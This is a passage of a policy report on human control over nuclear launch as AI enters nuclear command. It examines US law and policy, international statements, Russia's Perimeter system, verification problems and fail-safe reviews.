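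Training should include the leader as well as the staff, as even Lowther and McGiffin suggest. In Tao's experiment, seeing the machine fail once brought launches back to about the level of the group without AI. The machine was wrong in the final test, though, so the result does not show whether people with that training would still heed a correct warning. Exercises can also change policy. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American war game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its participants and contributed to a move away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

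Governments would then have to test whether people overrule the machine when it is wrong. In realistic drills, the system should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, without the participants knowing which. Testers would need to count both the false warnings people accept and the real ones they reject, because an officer who rejected every warning would catch every false alarm but miss every attack. Testers could show with 95 per cent confidence that a team accepts fewer than one false warning in 20 only if the team rejected 59 in a row. For fewer than one in 100, the team would have to reject 299 in a row. Warning crews and advisers could face that many false warnings over several years of drills, but a president almost certainly could not.

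## What governments have promised about human control

No treaty forbids a country from automating the launch of its nuclear weapons. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan) have each endorsed at least one statement that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A later government could drop almost all of these promises without breaking any law. The statements also differ on which steps a person must control, and some leave more room for an automatic trigger than others.

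### American policy and law up to 2025

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from a Stockholm peace research institute). The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that lead up to a launch order. Because the promise includes ending nuclear use, it also covers cancelling a delayed launch. However, the review does not list the critical steps, and it allows software at any step where a person also takes part.

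A president can replace a posture review without asking Congress because it is not a law. General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the promise of human control to the Senate in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office.

Congress put a weaker version into law in December 2024, in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the provision as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The provision opens with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal effect, that AI could help with communications, early warning and planning if the military takes care. It then sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in how the weapons work, the checking of messages from commanders, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section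 contains no ban, penalty or spending restriction.

The section also protects the execution of a president's decision without specifying how the president must reach it. If software picked a response from a president's stored list and sent the order to a submarine, the crew would still check the codes and fire, so people would be taking positive action to carry out something the president had once decided. A lawyer for the programme could argue that this complied. An opponent could reply that the software had undermined the checking of messages, since valid codes would no longer show that a commander had sent the order. The opponent's reading fits the section's purpose better, but the section provides no way to enforce it.

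Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. That may have been the aim, but the enacted wording does not guarantee it.

A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, would have gone further by forbidding the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Congress did not pass it. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. None of the provisions discussed there or in Kraus (2026), *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, concerns nuclear launch. The closest requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to give Congress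 a strategy for very advanced AI by 31 January 2027, including safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making".

### The attempt to pass a ban in 2026

The Trump administration has pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems behaving in ways their users do not want. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association reports that in March the head of Strategic Command called AI "integral" to its mission, for analysing and interpreting large amounts of data. This use is compatible with the 2022 promise if people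 still judge the results.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Under that policy, a supplier could object to a nuclear use only if the law forbade it, so the lack of a statutory ban now matters more.

Several senators have tried to restrict AI's role in nuclear launches by law. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Slotkin's office, justifies the ban on the grounds that the decision to launch should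 belong solely to the commander in chief. Taken literally, that reason would also rule out delegating launch authority to officers in advance, which the bill would not prohibit.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different wording on 10 June, as part of its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027. It would bar the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted the text, which came largely from a Democratic bill. Of the options before Congress, this wording best covers an automatic trigger, because it applies to the launch decision that software would make.

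Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed barring AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), but the committee left out the restriction on targeting. Her version could restrict the planning software that Strategic Command wants, because choosing targets is much of the work of preparing a nuclear option. Under the committee's version, software could draw up every option the president sees, as long as a person picked one.

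The definition of AI matters too. Rule-based software is enough to build an automatic trigger, so a ban limited to machine learning would miss the most likely design. Slotkin's bill uses the definition in a 2020 act, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. That probably includes software that follows fixed rules. The committee's draft mostly avoids this problem by naming autonomy as well as AI.

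The House committee's draft was less demanding. It required the Pentagon to update its rules on autonomous weapons within a year and to identify the human commanders responsible for the use of force. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The ban on AI launch decisions will become law only if it is in the version that both houses pass and the president signs.

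### What countries have told each other

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording closely follows the American posture review, including the word "informing". The paper leaves each government to decide which actions are critical, and it creates no legal obligation.

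The United States included similar language in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it before asking other countries to sign that November. Su and colleagues explain that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected because they feared that endorsing human control would make them seem to accept that a human decision to use nuclear weapons could be legitimate.

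The idea appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit on military AI. Its endorsers included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan may have very little time to exercise human control. During the fighting with India in May 2025, an Indian cruise missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to the prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. No official could investigate much in that time, so Pakistan's leaders could keep control only by letting the missile land before deciding how to respond.

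China's clearest commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own account of the meeting, but the commitment is not part of a treaty. It is also narrower than the one in the three-power paper, because it covers only the decision itself. Either country could let AI assess the warning, recommend a response and route the order without breaking the commitment.

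Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for more. Before the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Stockholm Initiative submitted a paper warning of design flaws, biased data and misuse. Austria and others had warned in 2023 of "error and fast-tracked escalation". These papers cover anything that might push leaders towards nuclear use, including AI in conventional forces. Review conferences work by consensus, so one government can block the final document, and even an agreed document would not amend the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left.

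In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not binding. The American vote did not withdraw the country's 2022 promise, but it suggests that Washington prefers to make such promises on its own terms. Russia had made no comparable promise.

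### Russia's position

According to *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), Russia has made no official statement on human control like those of the other four major nuclear powers. Saltini finds a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should remain central, which is useful evidence of opinion in Moscow but does not commit the government.

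The closest thing to an official Russian view came from Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In December 2024 he told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not yet fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. He added that weapons of such power need constant human attention. The word "currently" suggests that his first point could change as AI improves. His second point is closer to a principle, but he made it in an interview rather than a policy document.

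Russian diplomats have also resisted the terms such a promise would need. In UN discussions of autonomous conventional weapons, Russia called it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. It has argued that talks on rules for AI are premature while countries lack a common understanding of the terms. Su and colleagues report that some analysts attribute this to a wish to keep a military advantage. Perimeter may be another reason, because a precise promise of human control would invite questions about what the duty officers in the bunker are free to refuse.

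Su and colleagues nevertheless think that all five powers recognised by the treaty broadly accept human control as an unwritten norm. None of them has announced an automatic trigger, but this is only weak evidence for that view because a government could keep such a system secret.

### Two systems tested against the wording

The table shows how each text would apply to Perimeter and to the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, in which software authorises a response that the president chose in advance. None of these texts binds Russia, so the Perimeter column shows what each would mean if Russia accepted it. That column assumes that officers make the final decision, as the better evidence suggests.

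| Text | Legal force | Perimeter with duty officers | American automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | Presidential policy | Last step allowed; sensor checks doubtful | Forbidden |
| Three-power paper, 2022 | Political promise | Last step allowed; sensor checks doubtful | Forbidden |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political understanding | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy statement in a law | Allowed | Arguable if a crew fires the missiles |
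| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Binding if enacted | Allowed | Forbidden |

Perimeter's sensor checks may not meet the requirement in the posture review and the three-power paper that a person take part in the actions that inform a decision. The sensors check for nuclear explosions automatically, and the officers may have no other way to find out what has happened. If they can only read a panel of lights, a strict reader would conclude that machines supply all the critical information. A government that wanted to keep the system could answer that reading the panel counts as human involvement.

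If Perimeter can instead launch without any human decision, as Topychkanov describes, it would conflict with every text in the table except perhaps Section 1638. That section protects the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires human action, and a defender of Perimeter could argue that Russia's leaders made their decision when they switched the system on.

Supporters of the automatic mode could use the same defence against the Biden and Xi wording, arguing that the president decided to use nuclear weapons when filling in the list and turning the system on. But the listed responses are conditional, and in automatic mode the software decides whether the conditions have been met. The Senate draft is harder to evade because it applies to *any* decision to initiate a launch, including the software's finding that an attack matches an entry on the list.

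Predelegation passes all of these tests, since the officer who fires is a person. The British letters of last resort do too, because a captain has to conclude that the country has been destroyed. The texts also set no minimum time for a decision and do not require independent evidence. A president who simply approved the software's recommendation would satisfy the Senate draft. The posture review and the three-power paper offer some protection against this, but only if governments interpret "informing" to mean that people examine the warning rather than just pass it on.

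### Writing a ban that would cover submarines

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a realistic early goal. They believe no such system is yet in operation, so governments would not have to give one up. They would extend the ban to any vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a country could otherwise evade the ban by calling such a vehicle conventional.

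A ban of this kind would restrict uncrewed vehicles, most obviously Poseidon. It might not prevent automated launch from a crewed missile submarine, because the automation would be in the computer that sent the order. To prevent that, drafters would have to regulate the launch order as well as the weapon.

One possible rule would require a person to decide on each launch order after the attack that prompts it has been detected. This would exclude the automatic mode, which uses stored responses that the president chose beforehand. It would permit a reserve commander, a British captain with a letter, or a president who orders a delayed launch during an attack. It would also permit Perimeter if its officers have a real choice. The rule would not prevent a hasty or badly informed decision.

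Even Su and colleagues doubt that governments will accept sweeping bans on technology that might give them an advantage. They instead propose rules for behaviour, modelled on the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Navies could agree, for example, on how their uncrewed vehicles should behave near missile submarines. Such rules could make an undersea encounter less likely to turn into a crisis. They would be easier to negotiate than a launch ban because each side could see whether the other was following them.

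### What inspectors could and could not find

Saltini points out that even if all five powers promised human control, there would be no simple way to verify that they kept the promise. Arms control has usually worked by counting large objects. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can look inside a missile's nose cone. But an automatic trigger could consist of some software and a cable between two rooms. As noted earlier, inspecting the code would not verify human control either.

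Physical separation between the launch codes and the warning computers would be easier to inspect than software. A government could keep the codes in a container that only a person can open, with no electronic link to the computers, and let foreign inspectors look for a connection. The inspectors could then confirm that one command post had no automatic trigger, but they could not rule out an undeclared second post. The host would also worry that the visit had shown an enemy where to strike or how to block a genuine order.

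Exercises would be less intrusive. Observers could watch officers receive a simulated attack and see that no order went out until one of them acted. This would prove that the system has a manual mode, but not that it lacks an automatic one. The design Lowther and McGiffin propose has both, and a government could switch the automatic mode off for the day. Surprise tests on the live system would reveal more, but they would be reckless because they would feed a false attack into a machine that might respond to it.

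Governments could also exchange outlines of their launch procedures, the general conditions for delegating authority, and records of past false alarms. A government could lie, but its account would have to stay consistent for years with what spies, defectors and satellites reveal. The record of cooperation is poor. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing missile-warning data, but it never opened. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range arsenals, expired in early 2026, so a new agreement could not simply be added to an existing inspection system.

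Secret systems also need people to build and maintain them, and some of those people may reveal the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know about an illegal trigger and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 39 per cent in the first year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and 92 per cent within five years. This calculation assumes that people act independently, which is unlikely where the security services watch everyone. Perimeter stayed largely unknown in the West for its first eight years, until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

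### Why some people want a ban anyway

A ban that nobody can fully check may still work if cheating brings little benefit. A government that wants an automatic trigger to frighten its enemies has to tell them about it, which would reveal the violation. A secret trigger could only reassure its owners, and a reserve command post would do that legally. The ban would therefore work best against a threat like the one in the Estonia scenario, where a conqueror publicly puts a machine in charge, and least well against a frightened government that wanted a hidden dead hand.

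The country that kept its promise would also lose little if another cheated, because it could still retaliate with its submarines at sea. It would face a greater danger of accidental war, but building its own automatic trigger would add to that danger.

A ban can restrain a government even without foreign inspectors. Officials could refuse to fund a prohibited system, engineers could refuse to build it, and an officer who reported it would be defending the law. This works best where courts, auditors and legislators have some independence, so a ban would constrain the United States more than Russia or North Korea. An automatic trigger would endanger the United States too, so a ban would not require it to give up anything it should want, though American critics might still call the uneven effect unfair.

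The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. This is a reason to expect some cheating on a ban on automated launch, and not to base any military plan on it. It does not show that such a ban would be useless, because biological weapons can be useful to a government that hides them until it attacks, whereas a hidden launch trigger adds nothing to a threat.

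Some experts cited by Su and colleagues are more sceptical, calling promises that lack common definitions and ways to measure compliance "little more than an illusion of safety". This objection applies most strongly to the Biden and Xi sentence, which people could quote as proof that the problem is solved even though it does not cover warning or advice. More precise wording would partly answer the objection.

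### Fail-safe reviews

A government can examine its own systems without an international agreement. In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The United States carried one out after the Cold War and began another in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take AI into account.

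Isabelle Williams argues that older reviews could assume that equipment works largely as designed, that testing can show how it behaves, and that people remain central to decisions. AI weakens each assumption. Commercial companies develop most of it, and their staff seldom understand nuclear operations, and nuclear officers seldom understand advanced AI. Like Shanahan, she thinks reviewers have to examine how AI influences warning and advice as well as the final decision.

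Su and colleagues propose that such reviews cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. They also suggest that countries already cooperating on nuclear matters develop common methods for assessing these risks. Britain's defence ministry said in 2025 that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, but it gave no detail about nuclear command.

The main weakness of a fail-safe review is that other countries have to take its result on trust. The findings would be mostly secret, and a government could choose reviewers who will not embarrass it, or could deny reviewers access to the most sensitive equipment. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the questions in law and receiving the classified report. Governments could also publish the method and date of each review without revealing any faults.

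Unlike foreign inspectors, reviewers with full access could test for automated launch directly. They could start in a submarine's radio room and trace a launch message back through the relay aircraft and shore stations to the person whose decision created it. They could then check whether any software along the way could produce a valid message without that person. If so, the government could disconnect that software without waiting for a treaty.
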